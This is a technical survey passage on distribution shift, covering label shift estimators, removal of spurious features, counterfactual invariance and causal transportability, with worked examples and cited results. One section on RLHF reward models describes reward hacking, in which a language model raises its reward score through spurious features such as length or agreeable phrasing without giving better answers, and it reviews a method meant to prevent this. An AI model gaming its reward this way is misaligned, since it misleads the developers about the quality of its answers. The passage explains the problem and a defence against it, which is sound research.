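| Data and shift | EM, no calibration | EM, temperature scaling | EM, bias-corrected | RLLS, bias-corrected |
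|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, severe | 0.0080 | 0.0069 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |
| CIFAR-100, severe | 1.72 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-100, mild | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Eye disease, 90% healthy | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

Without calibration, EM usually did worse than the methods based on a confusion matrix. With bias-corrected calibration it usually did better, although RLLS had lower error for the mild shift with 100 classes. This exception makes sense because RLLS penalises estimates that are far from no shift, which helps most when the shift is small and each class has few examples.

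*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains these results. It proves that maximum likelihood converges to the right ratios if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed with probabilities, is invertible. The probabilities need not equal the true p(y | x). For example, the values 0.47 and 0.024 are calibrated even though they depend only on a person's flag.

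They also split the estimation error into two parts. The first comes from the limited number of new cases, m, and shrinks as 1/√m. The second comes from miscalibration, and more unlabelled data does not remove it. In a two-class example, they show that the error is proportional to the size of the shift and increases with the miscalibration. Suppose two classes are equally common in training, and a classifier that is right 84% of the time always reports 95% confidence. If one class then rises to 80% of cases, the maximum likelihood estimate of its frequency is 73%, however many new cases there are.

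A calibrated classifier keeps more information than a confusion matrix based on predicted classes, which treats probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 alike. When Garg and colleagues ran maximum likelihood on predictions reduced to a confusion matrix, the results were about as good as those from inverting the matrix. With finer probabilities, maximum likelihood had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than the other methods, depending on the size of the shift. The gain therefore comes from the calibration method rather than from using likelihood instead of linear equations.

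### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, makes the same assumption but addresses problems with many classes, where each column of the confusion matrix may be estimated from a few hundred examples at most. The method treats both the matrix and the new class frequencies as uncertain and links similar classes, such as car and bus, in a graph. The graph pulls the estimates for linked classes closer together, which makes those for rare classes more stable. The method gives a range of plausible frequencies for each class instead of a single number. Kimura reports better frequency estimates and higher accuracy after correction than leading methods on several datasets. The ranges account for sampling noise but not for the possibility that the distribution of inputs given the label has changed.

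Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, propose a method that needs less calibration than EM. It first counts the predicted classes of the cases the classifier is most confident about. It then goes through the remaining cases in order of decreasing confidence, corrects the predicted probabilities for each one using the class frequencies counted so far, and adds its most probable class to the count. Finally, it corrects the probabilities for all the cases using the resulting frequencies. They report that the method consistently beats EM on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, under several kinds of calibration and sizes of shift.

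Classifiers are very accurate on those tasks, and the method assumes a fairly accurate classifier. The method counts each person as belonging wholly to one class. The screening classifier's two probabilities, 0.47 and 0.024, are both below one half, so the method would count everyone as healthy and estimate a prevalence of zero.

### When the inputs given the label also change

All these estimators can fail badly if the label shift assumption is false. Suppose the prevalence rises to 30%, as before, but the classifier now detects only 60% of cases. It flags 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 25% of people, and inversion gives (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.21. This estimate is 9 points too low, but the flagged share gives no sign of the error, because label shift alone can produce any share between 10% and 80%.

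Tests for a change in class frequencies cannot show that only the class frequencies changed. Saerens and colleagues offer a likelihood ratio test that detected every real shift in their experiment and raised no false alarms. But both this test and the one based on predicted classes assume label shift, so a significant result shows only that something has changed.

A better check is whether the estimated frequencies can explain the rest of the data. We can divide the classifier's scores into high, medium and low, and count both high and medium as flags.

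| Score | Cases in training | Non-cases in training | Expected at 21% prevalence | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 2% | 12.3% | 10.4% |
| Medium | 30% | 8% | 12.7% | 14.6% |
| Low | 20% | 90% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The observed column assumes that detection fell because only 30% of cases now get a high score, while 40% get a low one. No prevalence reproduces all three observed shares. The 1.9-point discrepancy is far too large to be chance in a sample of 10,000 people, but the check could easily miss it in a sample of 1,000. Lipton and colleagues describe a more general version of the check that uses the inputs or features computed from them. They weight the training examples by the estimated ratios and compare them with the new examples using a kernel two-sample test. If label shift is a good approximation, the remaining difference should be about the size of sampling error.

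Some changes cannot be detected by any such check. Suppose two in seven of the cases now look exactly like non-cases, perhaps because a new strain causes none of the recorded symptoms. Detection falls to 5/7 × 80% + 2/7 × 10% = 60%, as before. The other five sevenths of the cases look like ordinary cases and make up 5/7 × 30% ≈ 21% of the population. The inputs therefore have exactly the distribution that label shift to that prevalence would produce. No test on unlabelled data can tell the two situations apart, however large the sample or rich the inputs.

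Labels can expose the wrong estimate, but only if they include people the classifier did not flag. Among flagged people, 72% have the disease, close to the 69% that the wrong estimate implies, so checking them would reveal little. Among unflagged people, 16% have the disease, compared with an implied 6%. Diagnoses for a random sample of 100 unflagged people would probably expose the error, but clinics that follow up only positive results never collect them.

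### Allowing restricted changes in the inputs

An analyst can sometimes relax the label shift assumption by specifying how the distribution of inputs within each class may change. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* assumes that each class consists of unknown subclasses and that only the subclass frequencies change. Its algorithm uses unlabelled cases to correct the classifier's outputs without retraining.

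The table of scores fits this assumption. Suppose severe cases get high, medium and low scores with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%, and mild cases with probabilities 20%, 30% and 50%. The classifier flags 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones. In training, three quarters of the cases were severe, so the overall detection rate was 80%. If only a quarter are severe in the new population, detection falls to 60%.

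The unknowns are now the shares of severe cases, mild cases and non-cases. A yes/no flag gives too few equations to find all three, but a score with three levels gives enough. The observed shares of the three score levels, 10.4%, 14.6% and 75.0%, give 7.5% severe cases, 22.5% mild cases and 70% non-cases, so the estimated prevalence is 30%, which is correct. This calculation assumes that the analyst knows how each subclass scores, and the problem is harder for an algorithm that must also discover the subclasses.

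In *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*, Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues (2013) also allow the inputs of each class to move and stretch. They estimate these changes together with the class frequencies by transforming and reweighting the training data to match the new inputs.

For example, a blood test's results in training follow a bell curve with variance 1 in each class, centred on 0 for non-cases and 3 for cases. A clinic flags results above 1.5, which catches 93% of cases and 7% of non-cases. Then a new machine adds the same unknown amount b to every result, and the prevalence becomes 30%. If b is 1, the clinic flags 51% of people, and the ordinary label shift estimate of the prevalence is 52%.

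The full distribution of results is enough to find both unknowns, π and b. Its variance is 1 + 9π(1 − π), which does not depend on b. A measured variance of 2.89 means that π is either 0.3 or 0.7, and a longer tail of high results indicates 0.3. The mean is b + 3π, so a measured mean of 1.9 then gives b = 1.

The 2013 method allows a different shift and stretch for each class, so it must estimate more from the same unlabelled data. It also depends on the change having the assumed form. A new machine may well shift every result by a fixed amount, but a strain of the disease that makes some cases look healthy does not, and the clinic would still need diagnoses to correct for it.

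## Removing a spurious feature when the label causes the inputs

In some anticausal problems, the class frequencies stay the same but the relation between a spurious feature and the label changes. Suppose half of all cases are positive and each input contains two yes/no features. The label causes the core feature, which matches it 80% of the time everywhere. The other feature is a tag that shares a hidden common cause with the label and matches the label 90% of the time in training. Among cases with the same label, the two features are independent.

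When the tag and the core feature disagree in training, the tag is right 69% of the time, so the best classifier always follows the tag and is 90% accurate. If the tag's relation to the label reverses, so that the two match only 10% of the time, this classifier's accuracy falls to 10%. A classifier that uses only the core feature is 80% accurate in both settings.

The tag is easy to drop if it has its own column in a table. In a photograph or a text it isn't a separate input, so a network will learn it along with everything else. But training data often record the attribute behind such a feature, such as the hospital or the patient's sex, and most of the methods below use that record during training.

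### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it means for a predictor to ignore an attribute Z. Let X(z) be the input that a case would have had if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′. Stress tests check this by editing inputs, for instance by changing the cuisine in a restaurant review to see whether the predicted sentiment changes. Natural data never includes both versions of a case, so Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that a developer can check without them.

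An invariant predictor can depend only on the part of the input that Z does not affect, which in the example is the core feature. The rules of d-separation then show when this feature, and so the predictor, is independent of the tag. In the anticausal case, the path between them is core ← label ← common cause → tag, and conditioning on the label blocks it. In a causal problem with a confounder, the path is core → label ← common cause → tag. Here the label is a collider, so the path is already blocked, and conditioning on the label opens it.

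| How the data arose | Condition on an invariant prediction |
|---|---|
| The label causes the inputs | Independent of Z among cases with the same label |
| The inputs cause the label, and a common cause links the label to Z | Independent of Z outright |
| The inputs cause the label, and selection links the label to Z | Independent of Z among cases with the same label |

The last row also requires the association to be "purely spurious", meaning that once Z is known, only the part of the input that Z does not affect helps to predict the label.

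A predictor can meet the right condition without being invariant, because the condition applies to distributions, not individual cases. Changing Z might turn some predictions from positive to negative and an equal number the other way. This cannot happen in the core and tag example, because any classifier that meets the within-class condition gives the same probability of a positive prediction with and without the tag.

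In anticausal problems, the invariant predictor with the lowest training error is also the best invariant predictor in a new population, provided the class frequencies stay the same and only the common cause or the selection changes. The same result holds in causal problems only under further assumptions, including that the association is purely spurious.

A predictor that is not invariant may do better than an invariant one in every environment. For example, suppose a mark appears on a scan only if the patient has the disease and the hospital uses a certain machine. In every hospital, any patient whose scan has the mark has the disease, but an invariant predictor has to ignore the mark because changing the machine would remove it.

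### What the wrong condition costs

In the example, the core feature is positive in 74% of tagged cases and 26% of untagged ones, because most tagged cases are positive. A classifier that follows the core feature therefore violates outright independence, even though it ignores the tag. If a developer imposes outright independence, a classifier that sees only the core feature can do no better than guess. One that sees both features can reach 57% accuracy in training by using the tag to cancel the association, but its predictions then depend on the tag, which the developer wanted it to ignore. It follows the core feature when the tag and core feature disagree, and when they agree it predicts their common value only 68% of the time.

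The opposite mistake is possible in causal problems. Suppose half of all product reviews are detailed and, independently, half are about books. Book reviews are always upbeat and the others never are. A review has a 10% chance of being voted helpful, plus 40 percentage points if it is detailed and another 40 if it is about a book. Detail is independent of tone overall, but among helpful reviews, 64% of the upbeat ones are detailed, compared with 83% of the rest. Requiring predictions to be independent of tone within each class would therefore rule out a predictor that uses only detail.

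Veitch and colleagues tested both conditions by fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, on Amazon reviews. They added a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero only if they are the same. One version compared the predictions for the two values of Z overall, and the other compared them within each class.

In an artificial test, the label was the star rating, which causes the text, and Z was a random suffix on common words such as "the". The rating and suffix matched in 30% of the training reviews. Swapping the suffix changed 1.4% of predictions under the within-class penalty and 2.8% under the best setting of the overall penalty.

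They then took the sentiment of real reviews as Z and swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. When the label was the product's category, which is an anticausal problem, the within-class penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swap. The overall penalty made them more sensitive, like the 57% classifier above. When the label was whether readers found the review helpful, which is a causal problem, the overall penalty worked and the within-class penalty did not. Without a penalty, the helpfulness model did worse than chance when the match between sentiment and label rose from 30% to 80%. The penalty that matched the causal direction made accuracy much steadier but slightly lowered it on the training distribution.

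The researchers set the strength of these associations by selecting reviews and adjusting the threshold for calling one helpful. A more natural test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words often accompany contradictions. Annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, so the task is anticausal. The within-class penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-predicted combination of label and negation, but the overall penalty did not.

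### Reweighting before penalizing

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, first remove the association between label and attribute by weighting the training cases. For label y and attribute v, the weight is

u(y, v) = p(y) · p(v) / p(y, v)

In the example, cases where the tag and label match get a weight of 0.25/0.45 = 0.56, and the others get 0.25/0.05 = 5. In the weighted data, the tag matches the label half the time, so it no longer helps predict the label, and the core feature is independent of the tag even without conditioning on the label. The overall penalty is therefore right for the weighted data, although it was wrong for the original data. Makar and colleagues apply this penalty to the network's internal representation.

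The weights would be enough with unlimited data, but with limited data they make estimates noisy, since 1,000 cases with these weights have an effective sample size of only 360. Makar and colleagues add the penalty to reduce this variance. They also found that the penalty helped on photographs of birds even when bird type and background were uncorrelated in training.

Their less artificial experiment predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the attribute. They sampled the training data so that 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. The table gives the AUC, averaged over five runs, on test data with the same association and on test data with none.

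| Method | Same association | No association |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Overall penalty, no weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Within-class penalty, no weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and overall penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The ordinary network looks like a poor baseline, because it scored 15 points below the network trained with weights even on data with the training association, where relying on sex should have helped it. The rise from 0.69 to 0.75 is a fairer measure of what the penalty adds. The within-class penalty did worse than weighting and penalizing together, although the diagram allows it. Makar and colleagues suspect that dividing small training batches by class makes the penalty hard to estimate. Their method also requires the developer to know which attribute to remove.

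### Features that mix the label and the attribute

Breaking the association between the label and the attribute is not always enough, because some features depend on both. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, call the attribute a nuisance and the data without the association the nuisance-randomized distribution. They obtain this distribution either with weights like those above or with a generative model that creates new inputs for each combination of label and nuisance.

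A version of their example has a numerical label y with variance 1, a nuisance z and two inputs:

- x₁ = y − z + noise with variance 1.5
- x₂ = y + z + noise with variance 0.5

Suppose z has variance 1.5 and is independent of y after randomization. The best prediction of y is then 0.30x₁ + 0.38x₂. Because x₂ is less noisy, it gets more weight, so the nuisance z does not cancel and the prediction equals 0.68y + 0.09z plus noise. Its mean squared error is 0.32, but this rises to 0.76 if z later becomes −5y plus noise of variance 0.5. The sum x₁ + x₂ = 2y + noise does not contain z. Predicting y as a third of that sum gives an error of 0.33 in both cases, only 0.01 more than the best prediction when z is independent of y.

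Puli and colleagues therefore look for a representation of the input such that, in the randomized data, the label and the nuisance are independent given the representation. Their method, nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD), is trained to find the representation of this kind that is most informative about the label. They prove that any such representation predicts at least as well as ignoring the inputs, however the relation between nuisance and label changes, provided the class frequencies and the mechanism that produces the inputs stay the same. If one of these representations contains all the information the others have about the label, it is the best of them under every such change. For chest X-rays, they used the parts of the image outside the lungs as the nuisance, so they didn't have to record every difference between hospitals. They report that NuRD could still predict pneumonia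 under strong spurious correlations.

Another option is to edit the inputs directly. Veitch and colleagues noted in 2021 that counterfactual versions of a text are hard to obtain, but language models can now write them. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) considers predicting someone's occupation from a biography when gender is the shortcut. The method instructs a language model to change only the parts that express gender, such as names and pronouns. This requires no retraining for each attribute, but it relies on the language model changing everything that reveals gender and nothing that reveals the occupation.

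### Why no fixed penalty works everywhere

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence condition is valid for every way the data could be generated. In their main diagram, the core features cause the label. If a common cause links an attribute to the label, the core features are unconditionally independent of that attribute. If the label causes the attribute, or selection links the two, the core features are independent of the attribute given the label. If the environment also influences the core features, for example because more women visit one hospital, only conditions that hold within each environment remain valid.

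They tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the association between colour and the label changes and rotation varies independently of the label. Their method, causally adaptive constraint minimization (CACM), takes the type of each association as given and applies the matching condition. The table shows accuracy (%) in an environment not used for training, where random guessing would score 50%. Invariant risk minimization looks for features that have the same best predictor in every training environment.

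| Method | Colour changes | Rotation changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9 | 61.9 | 25.2 |
| Matching features across environments | 29.7 | 62.2 | 24.1 |
| The same, within each class | 29.4 | 62.3 | 32.2 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 50.0 | 61.2 | 39.6 |
| CACM | 70.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 |

The methods hardly differ when only rotation changes, so CACM's advantage comes from colour. Part of that advantage may come from extra information, because CACM uses attribute labels, whereas the other methods compare whole environments. Identifying the type of association usually requires knowledge about the data. Kaur and colleagues show that the type can be inferred from the data itself in special cases, but not when the environment and the core features are correlated.

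Inputs that include both causes and effects of the label need a different condition. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) train one representation for the causes and another for the effects, and require the two to be independent given the label within each environment. They predict from only the first because they assume that the effects' relation to the label changes between environments. If that relation is the same in all the training environments, the method cannot determine which representation holds the causes.

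### Adapting to the new relation

All these methods discard the tag, which gives up 10 points of accuracy even when the tag's relation to the label has reversed. A classifier adjusted for the reversal could predict the opposite of the tag and be right 90% of the time. In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) propose to estimate the new relation from unlabelled cases and use it.

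They treat each combination of label and attribute as a class of its own, so the example has four classes. If the inputs given both label and attribute keep their distribution, the problem becomes label shift over these combined classes. The procedure is:

1. Train a classifier to predict the combination, and calibrate its probabilities.
2. Estimate the new share of each combination from unlabelled cases, using expectation maximization.
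3. Correct the probabilities for the new shares with Bayes' rule, as for ordinary label shift.
4. Add up the probabilities of the combinations that have the same label.

Unlabelled cases can reveal the reversal because the core feature still matches the label 80% of the time. If the tag matches the label with probability m, it matches the core feature with probability 0.8m + 0.2(1 − m) = 0.2 + 0.6m. The tag and core feature matched in 74% of training cases. If they match in only 26% of the unlabelled cases, the estimate of m is 0.1. Its standard error is about 9 points with 64 unlabelled cases and about 3 with 512, the two sample sizes that Sun and colleagues tried on coloured digits.

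For each class, examples where tag and label match then fall from 45% to 5% of the data, and examples where they don't match rise from 5% to 45%. For an input with a tag and a negative core feature, the probability of a positive label falls from 0.69 to 0.03.

| Tag matches the label in use | Following the tag | Core feature only | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
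| 10% | 10% | 80% | 90% |

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern on the coloured digits and in detecting fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays, with sex as the attribute. Models trained the ordinary way got worse as the association between label and attribute moved away from its training value, while the performance of invariant methods stayed level. Adaptation matched the invariant methods when the association was zero and outperformed them at other values.

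The gains were smaller on standard benchmarks, where Sun and colleagues did not control the shift. Adaptation raised average accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2% on bird photographs whose backgrounds had become less predictive. It made almost no difference on two datasets with little shift. On a collection of online comments, it scored 85.0%, while ordinary training scored 88.0%.

Adaptation needs labels for the attribute in training, examples of every combination, and unlabelled cases from each new population. It also fails if the core feature changes. Suppose the core feature comes to match the label only 60% of the time, while the tag still matches it 90% of the time. The two features then agree in 58% of cases, and the calculation gives m = 0.63. The adapted classifier would switch to the core feature and be 60% accurate, whereas following the tag would have kept it at 90%. If the attribute is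 something like sex or race, the law or a hospital's own rules may also forbid using it.

### Separating spurious factors in reward models

Reward models for language models have a similar problem. A reward model scores answers, and developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. They then train a language model to produce answers with high scores. If the reward model has learned to give higher scores to long answers or agreeable phrases, the language model can raise its scores without improving its answers, which is called reward hacking.

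In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to remove such features without naming them in advance. Their method, CausalRM, splits the network's representation of an answer into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A penalty limits how much information each part holds, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the original representation from both. A separate predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the rest of the network is trained to make it fail.

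On preference pairs from new datasets, CausalRM chose the better answer 85.6% of the time in mathematics, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. In dialogue it scored 62.3%, compared with 60.7% for GoalRM, the next best method. It did slightly worse than the standard model on some benchmarks, including MATH (58.4% against 60.2%) and SHP (53.9% against 54.2%). Language models trained with CausalRM solved 89.6% of new mathematics problems, compared with 88.5% for GoalRM and 83.1% for the standard reward model.

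Yang and colleagues also planted a spurious feature by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in training. In the test, they added it to 30% of each. Compared with normal training, this lowered accuracy on the original dialogue data by 11.4 points for the standard model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits the information in the representation without splitting the representation, lost 4.0 points, so most of the protection may come from limiting information.

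The design does not guarantee that the "causal" part contains only causes of people's preferences. The additional predictor drives information about preferences out of the non-causal part, including any spurious feature that predicts them. A tag that matched the preferred answer 90% of the time could therefore end up in the causal part, where it would affect the reward. Without labels for the attribute or a second environment, nothing in the training data distinguishes that tag from a real sign of quality. The good results for answer length and the planted phrase are evidence only about those two features, so developers would have to test any others separately.

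## Deciding from a causal diagram what carries over to a new population

The corrections for covariate shift, label shift and spurious attributes each assume a particular pattern of change. If a problem fits none of these patterns, an analyst can mark the suspected changes on a causal diagram and work out what the available data still determine about the new population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) developed this method in *External Validity* to carry experimental results from one population to another. They call a causal effect transportable if experimental and observational data from the first population, combined with only observational data from the second, determine it uniquely in every model that fits the diagram.

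### Selection diagrams

A selection diagram is a causal diagram with extra nodes, written S, that mark possible differences between the two populations. An arrow from S to a variable means that the variable's equation or noise distribution may differ between them. The environment variable in the earlier table of shifts had the same role.

An analyst who draws no arrow from S to a variable assumes that both populations produce that variable in the same way. Leaving out an arrow that belongs in the diagram can therefore lead to a wrong answer, while adding an unnecessary one can at worst prevent the analyst from reaching an answer. If S points at every variable, the analyst can learn nothing about the new population from the experiment.

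Moving from one population to the other means changing the value of S. If d-separation shows that S is independent of the outcome under some conditions, the outcome has the same distribution in both populations under those conditions. Both populations must have the same causal diagram apart from S, so the method doesn't cover two populations in which causation runs in opposite directions.

### Age, a proxy for age, and a step on the causal path

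In Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, an analyst wants to apply the results of a randomized trial in Los Angeles to New York. X is the treatment, Y is the outcome, P denotes probabilities in Los Angeles and P* denotes those in New York. Outside the trial, a hidden confounder may affect both treatment and outcome.

Suppose first that the only difference is age, Z, so S points at Z. Age blocks every path from S to the outcome, so the risk for treated people of a given age is the same in both cities. Treatment does not change anyone's age, so the age distribution under treatment is just New York's age distribution:

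P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

Suppose the risk under treatment is 0.1 for the young and 0.3 for the old. In Los Angeles, where 70% of people are young, treating everyone gives a risk of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16. In New York, where 40% are young, the same policy gives 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22.

Now suppose that neither study recorded age, but both recorded language skills, which depend on age and have no effect on treatment or outcome. In Los Angeles, 10% of the young and 80% of the old have strong skills, or 31% of everyone. In New York the figure is 52%. If New Yorkers have the same ages but learn earlier, S points at skill. The only path from S to the outcome is then S → skill ← age → Y, which is blocked because skill is a collider. The trial result carries over unchanged:

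P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

If 40% of young New Yorkers had strong skills, that would account for the 52%, and the risk would be 0.16, as in Los Angeles. But the same 52% would arise if skills depended on age exactly as in Los Angeles and 60% of New Yorkers were old, and the risk would then be 0.22.

Reweighting the trial by skill, as if skill were age, gives 0.19, which is wrong under both explanations. In Los Angeles, 77% of people with strong skills are old, so their risk under treatment is 0.25. If young New Yorkers learn earlier, only 46% of people with strong skills in New York are old, and their risk under treatment is 0.19. The risks differ because conditioning on skill opens the path between S and age.

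In the last example, Z lies on the path from treatment to outcome. The treatment is a drug that lowers cholesterol, it also affects heart disease in other ways, and New Yorkers' cholesterol responds to it differently. The formula is now

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z | x)

Suppose treated people have a risk of 0.5 if their cholesterol is high and 0.1 if it is low. Half of the treated people in Los Angeles have high cholesterol, so the average risk among them is 0.30. In New York a quarter of treated people do, so the average is 0.20. The formula for age would use the share of all New Yorkers with high cholesterol, treated or not. If half of New Yorkers take the drug and 75% of the others have high cholesterol, that share is 50%, and the formula would give 0.30 instead of 0.20.

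### The do-calculus

The formula for cholesterol follows from the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. Each rule requires an independence in an edited version of the diagram:

1. An observation can be dropped, so that P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if Y and Z are independent given X and W after deleting the arrows into X.
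2. An intervention can be replaced by an observation, so that P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if Y and Z are independent given X and W after deleting the arrows into X and out of Z.
3. An intervention can be dropped, so that P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if Y and Z are independent given X and W after deleting the arrows into X and then the arrows into every variable in Z that is not upstream of W.

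To transport an effect, the analyst looks for an expression in which S appears only in terms without an intervention. Terms with S can then come from observations in New York, and the rest from Los Angeles. Writing s* for the value of S that stands for New York, the derivation for cholesterol is:

1. P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*), by the definition of S.
2. This equals Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) · P(z | do(x), s*), from averaging over cholesterol levels.
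3. By rule 1, this equals Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | do(x), s*), because the drug and cholesterol together block every path from S to heart disease.
4. By rule 2, this equals Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | x, s*), because the drug and cholesterol have no common cause.
5. The last factor is P*(z | x), which gives the formula.

The formula could fail if a hidden factor such as diet affected both cholesterol and heart disease. Conditioning on cholesterol would then open the path S → cholesterol ← diet → heart disease, and step 3 of the derivation would be invalid.

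*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives an algorithm, sID, for larger diagrams. It splits the problem into groups of variables linked by hidden confounders. For each group, it checks whether the distribution under intervention is the same in both populations or can be worked out from observations in the new one. If every group passes one of these checks, sID combines the results into a formula. Researchers can also use the formula to see which variables they need to measure. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's larger diagrams, two of the variables don't need to be measured in either population.

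Bareinboim and Pearl prove that sID is complete, meaning that if it fails to find a formula, no other method can find one from the same diagram and data. They prove the same for the do-calculus combined with ordinary probability. Both results assume unlimited data and a correct diagram but nothing about the form of the equations, so an analyst who knows, for example, that two causes do not interact may be able to transport an effect that sID cannot.

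### When two models agree on all the data

The smallest diagram in which transport fails has a treatment that affects an illness, a hidden gene that affects both, and an S that points at the illness. Bareinboim and Pearl prove this by constructing two models that produce the same data but have different treatment effects.

In both models, half the people have the gene, and outside experiments, all of them and no one else take the treatment. In the study population, people fall ill if they have either the gene or the treatment but not both. In the new population, people fall ill in the first model if they have both or neither, and everyone falls ill in the second. The table gives the share of people who are ill.

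| | Study population, own choice | Study population, everyone treated | New population, own choice | New population, everyone treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Second model | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

An analyst can observe the first three columns, which are the same for both models. An experiment that treats nobody in the study population also gives 50% under both. The analyst wants to know the last column, but no amount of the available kinds of data can determine it. A trial in the new population would determine it.

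If S pointed at the treatment instead, transport would be easy, because the populations would differ only in who chooses to be treated, and a randomized trial removes the influence of that choice.

### Predictors and treatment effects

A treatment effect can carry over to a new population even when a predictor doesn't. Suppose that half the patients at each of two hospitals are severely ill, and that the records omit severity. The risk of death is 50% for severe patients and 10% for mild ones, and the treatment has no effect. The first hospital treats 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, so 42% of its treated patients die. The second hospital treats patients at random, so 30% of its treated patients die. The death rate among treated patients in a randomized trial at the first hospital would be 30%, which is also the rate if everyone at the second were treated. But a program trained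 on the first hospital's records to predict death from treatment would predict a 42% risk for treated patients at the second, because treatment is a collider between severity and S, the node that marks the difference between the hospitals.

Hidden confounding also matters less for prediction, as long as it stays the same across populations. Prediction requires only P*(y | inputs), which contains no intervention. An association due to a hidden common cause is therefore as useful as a causal one if no path connects S to the label given the inputs. However, records from the new population usually lack the label, and sometimes a developer has no records from it at all.

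*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) applies selection diagrams to a predictor's risk, its average loss in the new population. If the selection node S points only at the inputs, and the inputs cause the label without confounding, the change is a covariate shift, and importance weighting can estimate the risk.

### Several source populations

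An estimate for a new population can combine results from two source populations. Suppose a developer has no data from New York, but believes that cholesterol responds to the drug there as it does in Boston, and that heart disease depends on the drug and cholesterol as it does in Los Angeles. In the Boston trial, 40% of treated people have high cholesterol. In the Los Angeles trial, the risk of heart disease among treated people is 0.5 for those with high cholesterol and 0.1 for the rest. The risk under treatment in New York is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, which neither trial could give alone. This approach takes from each study only the parts it has in common with the target population. Pearl and Bareinboim contrast it with conventional meta-analysis, which averages the differences between studies.

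The target's risk may not be identifiable even when each of its mechanisms matches one in some source. Jalaldoust and colleagues give an example in which an input causes the label and a hidden confounder affects both. The label's mechanism is the same in the first source as in the target, and the input's mechanism is the same in the second. The target's risk is still not identifiable, because neither source shows how the confounder links the two mechanisms in the target.

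### Bounds when exact transport fails

A diagram may limit the risk in a new population even when it does not determine it. In the earlier chemical example, the classifier diagnosed disease in everyone exposed to the chemical, and was wrong for 47% of exposed people and 3% of the others. If only the exposure rate can change and the new rate is unknown, the error must lie between 3% and 47%. The upper bound is tight, meaning that some population allowed by the diagram reaches it, in this case one where everyone is exposed.

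Jalaldoust and colleagues find tight upper bounds for any selection diagram whose variables take finitely many values. When there is a single input and both it and the label are 0 or 1, they sort cases into eight types by combining the two input values with the four ways the label can respond to the input: always 0, always 1, equal to the input, or its opposite. A model of a population is then a list of the share of cases in each type, and such a list can represent any hidden confounder.

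In the example with two sources, the shares for each source must reproduce that source's data. The target must have the same frequencies of the four responses as one source and the same frequencies of the two inputs as the other. Finding a classifier's largest possible error in the target is then a linear program, an optimization problem that standard software can solve exactly. A classifier that predicts the opposite of the input was wrong in roughly 10% of cases in one source and 5% in the other. Its worst-case error in the target was about 18%, and no other classifier had a lower worst case.

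The number of types grows too fast to list them all for images, so Jalaldoust and colleagues replace the list with neural networks, one for each mechanism. Populations that share a mechanism use the same network for it. Training fits the networks to the source data while searching for the target in which the predictor does worst. A second procedure, causal robust optimization, then trains a new predictor on data from that worst target, finds the worst target for the new predictor, and repeats.

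The test used images of handwritten digits in which colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the diagram, only the mechanism for colour could change. The table gives estimated worst-case error, which would be 50% for random guessing. Group distributionally robust optimization minimizes error on the training environment where it is highest.

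| Method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% |
| Group distributionally robust optimization | 90% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 65% |
| Training on grey images | 25% |
| Causal robust optimization | 25% |

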